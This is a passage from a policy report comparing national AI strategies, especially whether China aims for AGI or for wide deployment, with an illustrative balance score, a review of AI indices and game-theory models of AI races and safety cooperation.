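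In the same plan, the government also promises to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", a line that has attracted less comment. "Build" is a firmer verb than "explore", but the promise appears under brain science in the plan's list of scientific breakthroughs. The AI entry in that list covers chips, software, model design and interpretability, and does not mention such a system, so this looks like a neuroscience research project rather than the centre of AI policy.

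The exploratory line is a weak capability goal in either translation, and the translations differ only in how ambitious they make it. This fits the deployment-first prediction better, but it rules out the claim that Chinese planners have no interest in AGI.

### Local plans and Zhu's institute

Local governments have used the term more freely than the national government. Beijing's city government and the science and education ministries backed Zhu's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence when it opened in 2020. The institute's task is to create "general intelligent agents" with the core mental abilities of a person. The state was therefore paying for AGI research, in the demanding sense, more than two years before ChatGPT.

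However, Zhu's methods don't look much like a race with OpenAI. He rejects the idea that general AI is just big data, computing power and large models, and prefers what he calls "small data, big tasks". Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reports how he describes Tongtong, a simulated child who began in a small room with toys, moved to a flat with a family, went to kindergarten and now lives in a town. Zhu's research needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, so a government with few good chips could easily support it.

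In May 2023, weeks after the Politburo meeting, Beijing's city government published measures for general AI that came closer to the American approach. Officials planned to pool computing power from several providers, subsidise it and give large-model teams priority. They also promised training data, research on algorithms and exploration of "new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems. Heide adds that officials called the need for computing power "urgent" and supported AI safety work on aligning models with human intent. The measures also list uses in government, medicine, finance and self-driving cars, which ChinaTalk's Skeptic regards as their real purpose. That reading seems too dismissive, because a city that only wanted medical software wouldn't need to fund the training of large models.

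The "general AI" label means less elsewhere. Johnson describes a general AI competition that Inner Mongolia held for more than 120 enterprises in December 2023, and another that Anhui co-hosted for over 300 project teams. Both were "innovation application" competitions, and Anhui offered subsidies to winners that set up in the province, which is how Chinese provinces usually compete for companies. Shanghai's 2025 programme is more serious as research, since it covers five fields, including robots, spatial reasoning and brain-inspired AI.

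The national industry ministry also named general AI in a funding round after the Politburo meeting, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. According to ChinaTalk, its projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 GPUs by 2025. If these chips were as fast as Nvidia's H100, they would need more than nine months to do the amount of training computation at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. At the time, American companies were building clusters of 100,000 chips.

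Beijing's programmes therefore support Johnson's view that parts of the Chinese state aim for AGI. The provincial competitions and the ministry's small data centres fit the sceptics' prediction, and none of the programmes suggests that the state is hurrying.

### What company leaders want

Chinese founders often talk about AGI as their American counterparts do. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said "Our destination is AGI". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to it with the Long March. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025, saying that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, as developers use the term.

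Wu has also given a commercial reason for pursuing AGI. He expects it to perform over 80% of human capabilities, and wages make up about half of world GDP, so whoever achieves it would create the world's largest industry. An executive could believe this without government encouragement. But Robin Li, the head of Baidu, has said that the most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI has retreated from foundation models. Zhu thinks most people in companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise money.

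Johnson cites Wu's statement as a sign that the "Party-state" now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. This is the weakest step in his argument, because sceptics also expect founders to talk about AGI. Statements by officials would be better evidence, but *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), from Chan's newsletter High Capacity, finds that officials mostly don't talk about AGI and that the open talk comes from technology leaders and researchers.

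The best counterexample to the view that China isn't pursuing AGI comes from Gao Wen, who leads a state laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI. In February 2025 he wrote in People's Daily that the world was moving from weak AI to "strong AI", a common term for human-like intelligence, and he called AI a strategic commanding height in competition between great powers. This is stronger evidence than a company's pitch to investors, because Gao has access to Xi and was writing in the Party's own newspaper, but it is still one scientist's opinion.

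Meetings between leaders and founders provide further evidence, because officials who wanted AGI could have asked for it there. Premier Li Qiang met Liang in early 2025, reportedly to discuss the annual government work report. The report that followed supported AI Plus, wide application of large models, and phones and computers with AI, according to ChinaTalk. The state does steer companies towards Chinese hardware and public contracts. Charles Sun of Yale, writing for DigiChina, points to a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and to energy subsidies that have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres with Chinese chips. Neither incentive depends on how close a company's models are to AGI.

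The deployment-first prediction fits this evidence better. Attributing OpenAI's aims to the White House would be just as misleading, although the White House has stated a capability goal of its own.

### Open models and the arguments of 2026

VandeHei (2026) reports in *Inside China's mind on AI* that by September 2026 Chinese open-weight models were about half a year behind the best American models and far cheaper to use, though he warns that there is no reliable way to measure the gap. Five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models, came from Chinese firms. Brookings adds that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

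A gap of only half a year shows that Chinese companies care about the frontier. But they release models for free, so American laboratories can download and study them. A government that thought the first country to reach AGI would win everything would probably have restricted the strongest models by now, yet the five-year plan and the work report both support open-source communities.

There are other explanations for open release. Sun argues that when computing power is scarce, a company can sensibly give its model away and compete on efficiency. Martin Chorzempa, also writing for DigiChina, notes that the plan doesn't stop laboratories such as Alibaba from keeping models closed. If Beijing began to require laboratories to keep their most capable models closed, that would be one of the clearest signs that its view had changed.

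Some people in China want more urgency. In *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’*, Zhou (2026) reported an academic's warning in July that China must not lose and must overhaul its system of innovation. This suggests the academic doesn't think the government is already treating the race that way. Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month was titled "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance". Its cooperative tone fits the sceptics' view, but any leader would sound cooperative at a meeting on governance, so it is weak evidence about China's aims.

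### Chips: choice or necessity?

The sceptics' main evidence is China's concentration on applications and efficiency. American export controls make it ambiguous, because a country without enough good chips would have to do the same even if its leaders wanted AGI above all. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that China would build clusters of 100,000 chips if it could get them. The Skeptic replies that China added over a million AI chips in 2024 alone, enough for several such clusters, but that they sit in small and often underused data centres because no investor believes in AGI strongly enough to bring them together.

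The Skeptic's figure doesn't prove that much. Many of those chips are weaker than Nvidia's best, different companies own them, and most of them may be busy serving customers. But if AGI were the government's first priority, it would probably have tried to gather some of them for a single project. Its national computing network connects scattered data centres and sends work to those with spare capacity, which helps ordinary users more than it helps a team that has to train one huge model in one place.

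China's response to the H200 is more revealing because the government had a choice. After Washington allowed sales of this powerful Nvidia chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. Officials in a hurry to build AGI would have bought as many as they could. Johnson could reply that Chinese officials want an AGI they fully control, which requires Chinese chips. That would be consistent with China aiming for AGI, but not with China racing to build it.

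Before October 2022, Chinese companies could still buy the best American chips, so export controls can't explain the government's AI priorities in that period. According to ChinaTalk, officials then concentrated on facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation, and the national AI "megaproject" spread about $300 million over dozens of small research projects. But Washington had no AGI project then either, so these choices only show what China preferred before most governments took AGI seriously.

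China would have reasons to spread AI even if it had plenty of chips. Its population has fallen for four years in a row, as VandeHei reports. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* explains that Beijing expects to have fewer resources in the coming decades and sees higher efficiency as urgent. Chip limits probably strengthen the preference for deployment but don't seem to have created it.

Chinese regulation is weaker evidence that China isn't pursuing AGI than the sceptics suggest. Baidu showed its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for permission to open it to the public, which ChinaTalk's Skeptic takes as proof that Beijing isn't racing. But the American government now also reviews frontier models before release, and it still insists that the country must lead. Reviewing public chatbots also doesn't stop a laboratory from training a stronger model in private.

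ChinaTalk's editors said they would reconsider their view if the government or large investors began to concentrate resources radically and changed their tone in public. The line on general AI in the 2026 plan is a small change of tone. The plan also calls for feasibility studies on "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", which could provide the missing concentration of resources. If planners build one and reserve it for a few laboratories that train general models, that will support Johnson's case much more strongly than official wording can. If they rent it out to factories, hospitals and start-ups, it will be more infrastructure for AI Plus.

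## Combining the indicators into one score

For most countries, including China, outsiders can't tell how much public computing power will train frontier models and how much will serve factories and hospitals. Enabling goals are a large part of most plans, so anyone who gives a plan a single score has to assume a split. It is safer to calculate the score across the whole range of possible splits and see how much it changes.

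### A formula for the balance

Governance goals come out first. The other goals divide into a capability share c, a deployment share d and an enabling share e, which add up to 1. Suppose that a fraction λ (the Greek letter lambda) of the enabling share ends up serving capability and the rest serves deployment. Capability then has c + λe in total and deployment has d + (1 − λ)e. The balance B is the first minus the second:

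B = c − d + (2λ − 1)e

B runs from −1, when everything serves deployment, to +1, when everything serves capability. If the enabling goals serve both equally, λ is 0.5, the last term is zero and B is c − d. The lowest possible score is c − d − e (λ = 0) and the highest is c − d + e (λ = 1). These differ by 2e, so a plan made up mostly of enabling goals has a very wide range of possible scores.

Here are two invented plans.

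| Plan | c | d | e | Lowest B | Midpoint | Highest B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The ranges overlap between −0.4 and 0. If 90% of the first government's enabling share served capability and 10% of the second's did, the scores would be −0.08 and −0.30. The first government would seem more interested in capability, although it gives capability goals a third as much space as the second does.

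If λ is the same for both plans, the second scores 0.4 to 0.6 higher at every value of λ. Computing power therefore affects their ranking only if the two governments use it quite differently. In general, two plans with the same λ can swap places as λ changes only if their enabling shares differ by more than their values of c − d do.

### Scores for stated objectives

The scores below are this report's own illustration, and another coder would get somewhat different ones. They are based on the earlier counts of objectives in each government's plan, with every objective weighted equally.

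The US AI Action Plan has 19 objectives outside governance. The five capability goals include the four that aim to keep rivals behind. China's AI Plus has six fields and eight supporting tasks. The global cooperation field is labeled both deployment and governance, so it counts as half a field here. The Saudi count leaves out the "ambition" theme, which doesn't clearly belong to any type.

| Plan | Capability | Deployment | Enabling | Lowest B | Midpoint | Highest B |
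|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 6 | 8 | −0.47 | −0.05 | 0.37 |
| China | 1 | 6.5 | 4 | −0.83 | −0.48 | −0.13 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| EU | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| India | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| UAE | 0 | 2 | 5 | −1 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

The American plan leans further towards capability than the Chinese one at any shared value of λ. Using a different value for each country could reverse the order, but the difference would have to be large. Even if all of China's enabling goals served capability, the American plan would still lean further that way unless fewer than about 41% of American enabling goals did.

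The result is more sensitive to the coding of the four objectives about rivals, which depends on whether holding China back counts as wanting the best models. If a coder sets these objectives aside with the governance goals, the American midpoint falls to −0.33. China then moves ahead when λ is below about 0.11 for both countries, and also in many cases where λ differs between them.

The score can be calculated under each of the two readings of China's interest in AGI. For the sceptics, who think China's computing power is mostly for applications, λ might be 0.25, which gives China −0.65. For Johnson, who thinks AGI is central to Chinese strategy, λ might be 0.75, and counting the five-year plan's line on general AI as a second capability goal then gives −0.20. Both scores are negative, but this is weak evidence against Johnson, because the count treats AGI as one goal among a dozen or so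 and can't measure its priority.

The same problem affects the other countries. The United Kingdom's midpoint is slightly above the American one because its plan has only three goals, one of which is the vague ambition to be "an AI maker". The White House demands the most powerful systems, but it also lists eight enabling objectives, which lower its midpoint. The EU, India and Saudi Arabia get identical scores, although their plans have little in common beyond an emphasis on inputs.

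### Scores for targets and money

| Evidence | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | −0.47 to 0.37 | −0.83 to −0.13 |
| Numerical targets | No score | −1 |
| Public money | −1 to −0.07 | −1 to 1 |

The US AI Action Plan has no numerical targets to score. China's main targets, the AI Plus percentages and the numbers of industrial agents and applications, are all deployment goals. China's score of −1 has no range because none of these is an enabling target, but it is less precise than it looks because the AI Plus percentages are undefined.

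The American money score uses the Pentagon's budget request for autonomy and AI, excluding the classified item, and the request for the office that runs the Genesis Mission. These requests total $54.1 billion for deployment and $47.2 billion for enabling goals. The Chinese score uses the third Big Fund, which is entirely enabling, so B can be anything from −1 to 1 and the budget doesn't indicate the balance.

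The other budgets are nearly as uninformative. The EU's computing programmes and Apply AI together could score anywhere from −1 to 0.94. Britain's range is −0.6 to 1, because its Sovereign AI Unit counts weakly towards capability. Abu Dhabi's digital strategy scores −1, though larger sums go through state investors whose aims are unclear. Saudi Arabia publishes too little to score.

India's score ranges from −1 to 0.67 based on the approved budget. Tracing the money to the developers of home-grown models narrows the range, but the result depends on how those models are classified. If they count as deployment, as they should under the earlier rule, the range is −1 to −0.28. If a coder assumes that India wants them to be the world's best, it is 0.14 to 0.87. These two ranges don't overlap, so for India the label for one kind of programme matters more than any assumption about λ.

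A score based on shares also doesn't reflect how much is spent. On the earlier assumption that the largest American technology companies spend a fifth of their AI money on frontier models and the rest on serving customers, their score would be −0.6, but that fifth is more than the Pentagon's whole AI request. The consultancy BCG (2026) reports that capital spending by the top technology companies passed $400 billion in the United States in 2025, against $63 billion in China. If firms in both countries divided their money the same way, they would get the same score, although the American firms spent over six times as much.

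### How weights change the ranking

The last step would be to merge the rows into one score per country. With the midpoints for objectives and money, and equal weights, the United States scores −0.29 and China scores −0.24. China would therefore appear to aim slightly more for capability than the United States, which is hard to believe. This happens because the midpoint for China's money is 0, which reflects only a lack of information.

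If objectives get more than about 56% of the weight, the United States moves ahead. Adding targets also reverses the order, because China's score of −1 lowers its average to −0.49, while the United States has no targets score. The same evidence can therefore produce either ranking, depending on the weights and indicators a researcher chooses.

This is a familiar problem with composite indicators, which combine several measures into one. The standard guide, the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), calls weights "essentially value judgements". Equal weights are a judgement too, since counting each American objective once gives data centre permits as much weight as the science of AI. Permits, the power grid, chip plants, secure data centres and skilled workers count as five separate goals. If the White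 House had written those five as one, the American range would narrow from between −0.47 and 0.37 to between −0.33 and 0.2, with no change in policy.

The OECD handbook shows the effect of weights using the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index. It weights the index's eight indicators for 23 countries in five ways, including equal weights, a statistical method, expert judgement and a "benefit of the doubt" method that looks for the most favourable weights for each country. Finland comes first every time, but South Korea ranks anywhere from second to sixth and Norway from fifth to 16th. Technology exports, which help South Korea, get 6% of the weight under one method and 21% under another.

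A government that dislikes its rank can look for weights that improve it. *Rank-optimal weighting* (2016) is about finding the weights that place a chosen country as high as possible in the OECD's Better Life Index. Doing the same for each country would be a useful check on a ranking of AI plans. If reasonable weights could put a country at either the top or the bottom, its position would mean little.

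A weighted average also lets a surplus in one measure make up for a deficit in another, which the OECD calls compensability. The balance formula has the same problem because it subtracts deployment from capability. A government that splits its effort equally between the two scores 0, and so does a government with only enabling goals if λ is 0.5. The first wants to lead in everything, as the White House says it does, while the second may not have decided what it wants. Geometric averages, which multiply the measures instead of adding them, reduce compensability in ordinary indices, but they wouldn't help here because the score is meant to measure a balance.

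The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards*, also from the JRC, recommends publishing ranks and scores with confidence intervals. The ranges from −1 to 1 serve the same purpose, although they are not statistical confidence intervals because no value of λ is more probable than another. The guide also suggests at least 65% data coverage for each country. The United States has scores on two of the three kinds of evidence, or 67%, so it only just qualifies.

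### What existing AI indices measure

Several organisations already rank countries on AI. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) reviews nine of these rankings and sorts most of them into two groups, one on developing and adopting AI and one on governing it responsibly. None of them is designed to measure a government's aims.

The Global AI Index, from the British news company Tortoise Media, comes as close as most. In its 2023 edition it scored 62 countries on seven criteria, and Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, list the weights:

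| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Research | 0.26 |
| Commercial ventures | 0.24 |
| Talent | 0.15 |
| Development | 0.14 |
| Infrastructure | 0.11 |
| Operating environment | 0.06 |
| Government strategy | 0.04 |

Government strategy has the smallest weight in the index, so a country could completely rewrite its plan and its score would hardly change. The other indicators mostly measure a country's strength in AI. Research has the largest weight, but its scores have a correlation of about 0.85 with both development and commercial ventures, so the index partly counts the same thing three times.

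Campello and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on the weights. When they moved 0.01 of the weight from operating environment to infrastructure, Canada and South Korea swapped fifth and sixth place. They then drew weights at random many times and compared the countries pair by pair. The United States and China kept the first two places, but the United Kingdom dropped from fourth to seventh. The top two places are therefore reliable as a measure of strength, but the United Kingdom's fourth place is less certain.

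Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* covers 36 countries with 42 indicators, such as publications, investment, notable models and supercomputers. Its policy indicators record whether a country has a national AI strategy, how many AI laws it has passed and how often its legislature mentions AI. An ambitious strategy counts the same as a modest one. Users can change the weights because, as Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* explains, people disagree about what makes a country strong in AI. Adjustable weights are a good way to present an uncertain index, though most newspapers will print the default ranking.

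NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* reports that the United States scored 78.6 on the Stanford measure and China 36.95, with India third. *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, an opinion piece in the trade publication Fierce Network, put China first with 96.0 and the United States tenth with 88.7. Its six equally weighted dimensions include utilities, connectivity and "operational sovereignty", which favour countries with good public infrastructure. Neither ranking is strong evidence of what a country's AI plan aims for. India's third place, for example, is compatible with a national mission that doesn't try to match the world's best models.

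BCG measures the supply of AI with 19 variables, including venture capital, researchers, electricity prices and data centres. Only one of the 19 measures the average capability of a country's frontier models. BCG doesn't adjust for population, because it thinks competition in AI supply depends largely on scale. Its scores are less useful for classifying goals than its description of the United States as trying to win through scale and China as putting rapid adoption first.

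Two other indices are closer to particular types of goal. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, measures how ready governments are to use AI in public services, which is a deployment goal. But having a national strategy is only one of its roughly 40 indicators, according to Puerta Pereira, and many of the others, such as broadband quality, are not specific to AI. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) covers governance, the type of goal that the balance formula leaves out. It records whether governance measures exist and what they are like, but not whether they work.

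An index of strength can still help to interpret a plan. A promise to have the best models is more believable from a country near the top of these tables, and a country near the bottom may write about adoption because it has no other realistic choice. But a researcher who used strength to measure aims would conclude that the United States has a capability goal because its companies are good at building models, and would conclude the same if the White House had never written a plan.

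### When a profile is better

A single score is useful when its parts tend to move together. According to a European Commission presentation, the World Justice Project added an overall score to its Rule of Law Index after a 2012 JRC audit found that one number would capture 81% of the variation in the index's main factors. In the evidence on AI plans, the United States and China rank in one order on objectives and the reverse order on money, and one of the two has no targets, so a single score would hide the most interesting findings.

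A composite score can also be reliable at the extremes and unreliable in between. The same presentation quotes the economist Martin Ravallion, who said of the World Bank's Doing Business rankings that "Only top and bottom seem reliable." Most of the countries with AI plans are in the middle. The midpoints for the EU, India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are within 0.04 of each other, and their ranges are each at least 1.4 wide.

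For these reasons, a profile, which sets the indicators side by side without adding them up, suits this comparison better. The European Commission's *AI Watch Index 2021*, for example, reports 22 indicators in five groups and no overall score. A published index can also be read as a profile. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) takes the five components of the OECD.AI Index, which the OECD (2026) designed to measure national AI capabilities and progress on its AI recommendation, and compares each country with the median on each component. The comparison shows where a country is unusually strong or weak, but it covers only 38 countries, not including China.

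A profile of the two largest plans could look like this.

| Indicator | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main stated aim | The most powerful systems, then applications | AI throughout the economy and society |
| Rival named in the main plan | Yes | Not in the aims of AI Plus |
| Numerical targets | None in the AI Action Plan | Deployment |
| Largest public programme | Military drones (requested) | Chips (approved) |
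| Main rules | Chip controls that hold back a rival | Reviews of chatbots for the public |
| Evidence of delivery | Outside audit, 7 of 103 recommendations completed | No comparable review |

The table is longer than a score and harder to summarize, but it lets a reader see which rows are well supported and which have gaps. It also separates two aims that B combines, having the best models and holding back a rival. A government could have the first aim without the second.

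The score is more useful than a profile for tracking a single country over time. If the same coders apply the same codebook to each new American or Chinese plan, their doubtful decisions will affect every edition in much the same way, so a large change in B would probably reflect a real change in the text. The coders would still have to check that the government hadn't simply split one objective into five.

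## Why the kind of goal might help or hinder safety cooperation

Whether a plan leans towards capability or deployment matters for safety only if it changes how governments behave. Safety cooperation always requires them to give something up, such as time spent on tests, secrets that inspectors might see or freedom to use AI as they like. The argument for planning around outcomes is that it should make these sacrifices easier to accept.

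Aiming for specific uses rather than the most capable models might make safety cooperation easier for three reasons. First, countries can share the gains from use. If Chinese hospitals catch more cancers with AI, American hospitals lose nothing and may learn how to do the same, whereas only one country can have the best models. Second, use is easier to observe than capability, since statisticians can survey firms but a laboratory can keep a strong model to itself for months. Third, a government that doesn't expect a decisive advantage from coming first has less reason to skip safety work.

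*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that if the United States and China both put enormous value on being first to superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, they would have less time and money for safety research, become more secretive, and find it harder to cooperate.

### When a government would cut safety

A small model shows what the claim about prizes depends on. Suppose a government can speed up its AI development by cutting safety work, and does so if

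pV > rL

Here p is the added chance of leading, V is the value of leading, r is the added risk of a serious accident and L is the loss if one happens. With p = 0.1, r = 0.1 and L = 50 (all invented numbers), the expected loss rL is 5. If V is 100, the expected gain pV is 10 and the government cuts safety. If V is 30, the expected gain is 3 and it doesn't. The expected gain equals the expected loss when V is 50.

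V is the difference between what the leader and the follower gain from AI, not the total value of AI. If the leader gets 120 and the follower 20, V is 100. If the follower instead gets 90, because most of the benefit comes from using AI that anyone can buy, V is 30. A government can therefore expect enormous gains from AI and still have little reason to race.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the think tank RAND analysed a similar choice for two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Each country either develops AGI carefully or accelerates. If both do the same, each has a 50% chance of getting there first. If only one accelerates, its chance rises, but both countries bear the added risk. With the payoffs above, a 60% chance for a country that accelerates alone and an expected accident cost of 5, one country's payoffs are:

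| Value of leading | Its own choice | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 100 | Careful | 70 | 55 |
| V = 100 | Accelerate | 75 | 65 |
| V = 30 | Careful | 105 | 97 |
| V = 30 | Accelerate | 103 | 100 |

When V is 100, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 65 each, although they would get 70 each if both were careful. When V is 30, each country does best by matching its rival. Both can stay careful, but if both start out accelerating, neither gains by slowing down alone.

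An outcome plan in one country is therefore not enough. A government with V = 30 would still accelerate if it expected its rival to, because in this model one country accelerating is enough to create the accident risk. If each accelerating country added its own cost of 5, the government with V = 30 would stay careful and get 97 instead of 95. The paper mentions risk that grows when both countries accelerate as a possible extension, and this assumption matters a lot for whether one cautious country can make a difference.

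Abraham and colleagues also let the race run for many rounds, with each country earning something from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. If each sticks to one strategy, careful development by both is stable when

((1 − q) / q) × (pV − c) < C − F

where q is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round and c is the expected accident cost. C is what a country earns per round while both are careful, and F is what it would earn by accelerating alone. With q = 0.9, pV = 10 and c = 5, the left side is about 0.56. Careful development would have to earn only 0.56 more per round to outweigh a prize of 100.

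This is the best formal support for outcome planning, because regular gains from use can outweigh a distant prize, but only if the careful path yields more in the meantime. If rushing AI into offices and clinics yields more than testing it first, C − F is negative, and gains from use push a country to accelerate.

The model also doesn't show whether rewriting a plan would change V. Governments may choose outcome goals because they already think the prize for leading is small. In that case, if an American president replaced "the most powerful AI systems" with "fewer missed cancers", officials' beliefs and companies' incentives would stay much the same. The new plan could still have some effect, because rivals use plans to guess a government's intentions, and ministries with money for medical AI will lobby to keep that money.

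### Rivalry, competitors and information

The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability one minus its safety level.

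A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Like V in the small model, enmity is what a team loses by coming second.

They solve the model for three cases: nobody knows any team's skill, including their own; each team knows only its own; and everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these disaster risks when μ is 1:

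| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own skill only | All skills public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, which supports outcome planning. More competitors usually increase it, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, having more teams makes it less likely that a weak team wins by taking risks.

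Surprisingly, the risk in every row is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill, and more openness can raise it. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 3, the risk is about 15% if each team knows only its own skill and 30% if all skills are public. A leading team that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut corners.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) disputes part of this. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the highest score always wins, but research also depends on luck. The 2023 model adds a "decisiveness" parameter, m, which sets how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A score 0.1 higher than a rival's gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 2 and an 88% chance when m is 20. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that public information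 is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high (above about m = 6 in their main example).

Their historical cases show why secrecy can be dangerous too. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed the United States was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But openness could also spur a race. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Americans could see that a close rival was ahead, and President Eisenhower gave their own satellite programme a higher priority.

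In both models, each team chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other, and hidden progress makes restraint harder. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is a firm's top development speed. When the better model gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If firms can hide new models for a time T, a firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of T × (1 − g) before its rival can react. If T is six months and g is one half, that lead equals three months of development at full speed.

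A lasting safety agreement resembles this game more than a single choice, because governments can respond when they catch each other cheating. Being able to observe each other should therefore help, but only if they observe the right thing. They can learn almost nothing about an unreleased model from a survey of how many firms use AI, and the conflicting estimates of Chinese use show that even use is hard to measure. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who work inside the companies and track their progress. A government whose main goal is use may be more willing to let them in, since it has less to lose if others learn how strong its models are.

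### How much does the prize matter?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control over superintelligence would have to be before two states preferred to pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable states with fairly predictable technology, its formulas give a threshold of about 1.6 times the value of winning safely if the winner takes everything, and about 0.8 times if the loser still gets 30% of that value.

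These figures apply when each state expects the other to pause too. To pause while its rival races, a state would have to think the cost was about 8.9 times the value of winning, or 5.9 times with the smaller prize. Between the threshold for pausing together and the threshold for pausing alone, both states prefer a joint pause, but neither will pause unless it expects the other to. A smaller prize makes a pause easier to agree on, but the states still need to trust each other.

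Some evidence suggests that people respond to prizes in this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) cites earlier contest experiments in which people often took greater risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all. Its own two-player experiment links unsafe choices to falling behind. These results are only suggestive for governments, which have more advisers than laboratory volunteers do.

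A smaller prize also removes only part of the incentive to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides that incentive into impatience about the future, the harm a developer's risks do to others, and the contest itself. Planning around outcomes mostly weakens the last of these.

### Distrust and relative gains

Fear of each other can push governments into a race even when none of them hopes to gain from it. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, the steps one country takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond, and everyone can end up worse off. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when countries can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

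Civilian uses of AI seem to do well on this second condition, because software that reads mammograms is unlikely to alarm another country's military. But a model that schedules hospital staff can also schedule supplies for an army. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's civilian and military uses are so similar that inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets to check an agreement. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, such as through special hardware or watermarks that others can verify. If this worked, a country that planned for civilian use could prove it.

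Shared gains can also cause trouble if one side gets more of them. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states worry about a partner's gains as well as their own, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. In his formula, a state that gains G while its partner gains H values the deal at

U = G − k(H − G)

where k measures how much it minds the gap. Suppose that sharing reports of AI accidents is worth 5 to the United States and 8 to China. With k = 1, Washington values the deal at 2 and accepts it. With k = 2, the value is −1 and it refuses, although it would have been safer with the deal.

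Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that such worries block cooperation much less when many states are involved, because a state that refuses a deal may fall behind all those that accept it. His argument applies less to AI, where two countries are far ahead. But a government would find it hard to use a lower risk of accidents against its rival, so k should be smaller for safety than for chips or trade.

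Governments can also share the benefits of using a technology in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Stafford and Trager, models a pact in which a country that is behind gives up one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer as long as both countries prefer the exchange. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a similar bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers states peaceful nuclear technology if they don't build weapons. But Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the countries is the right size.

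### Will governments focused on use care about frontier risks?

A government that sees AI mainly as a tool for factories may give little thought to models that could help someone build a weapon or escape their developers' control. Rinehart describes American officials and researchers as obsessed with safety and AGI, and Chinese policymakers as far more concerned with adoption. Just Security found that the 2025 American action plan was more detailed about frontier risks than its Chinese counterpart. The American plan names types of danger and assigns particular agencies to test for them, while the Chinese plan mostly calls for risk assessment in general terms.

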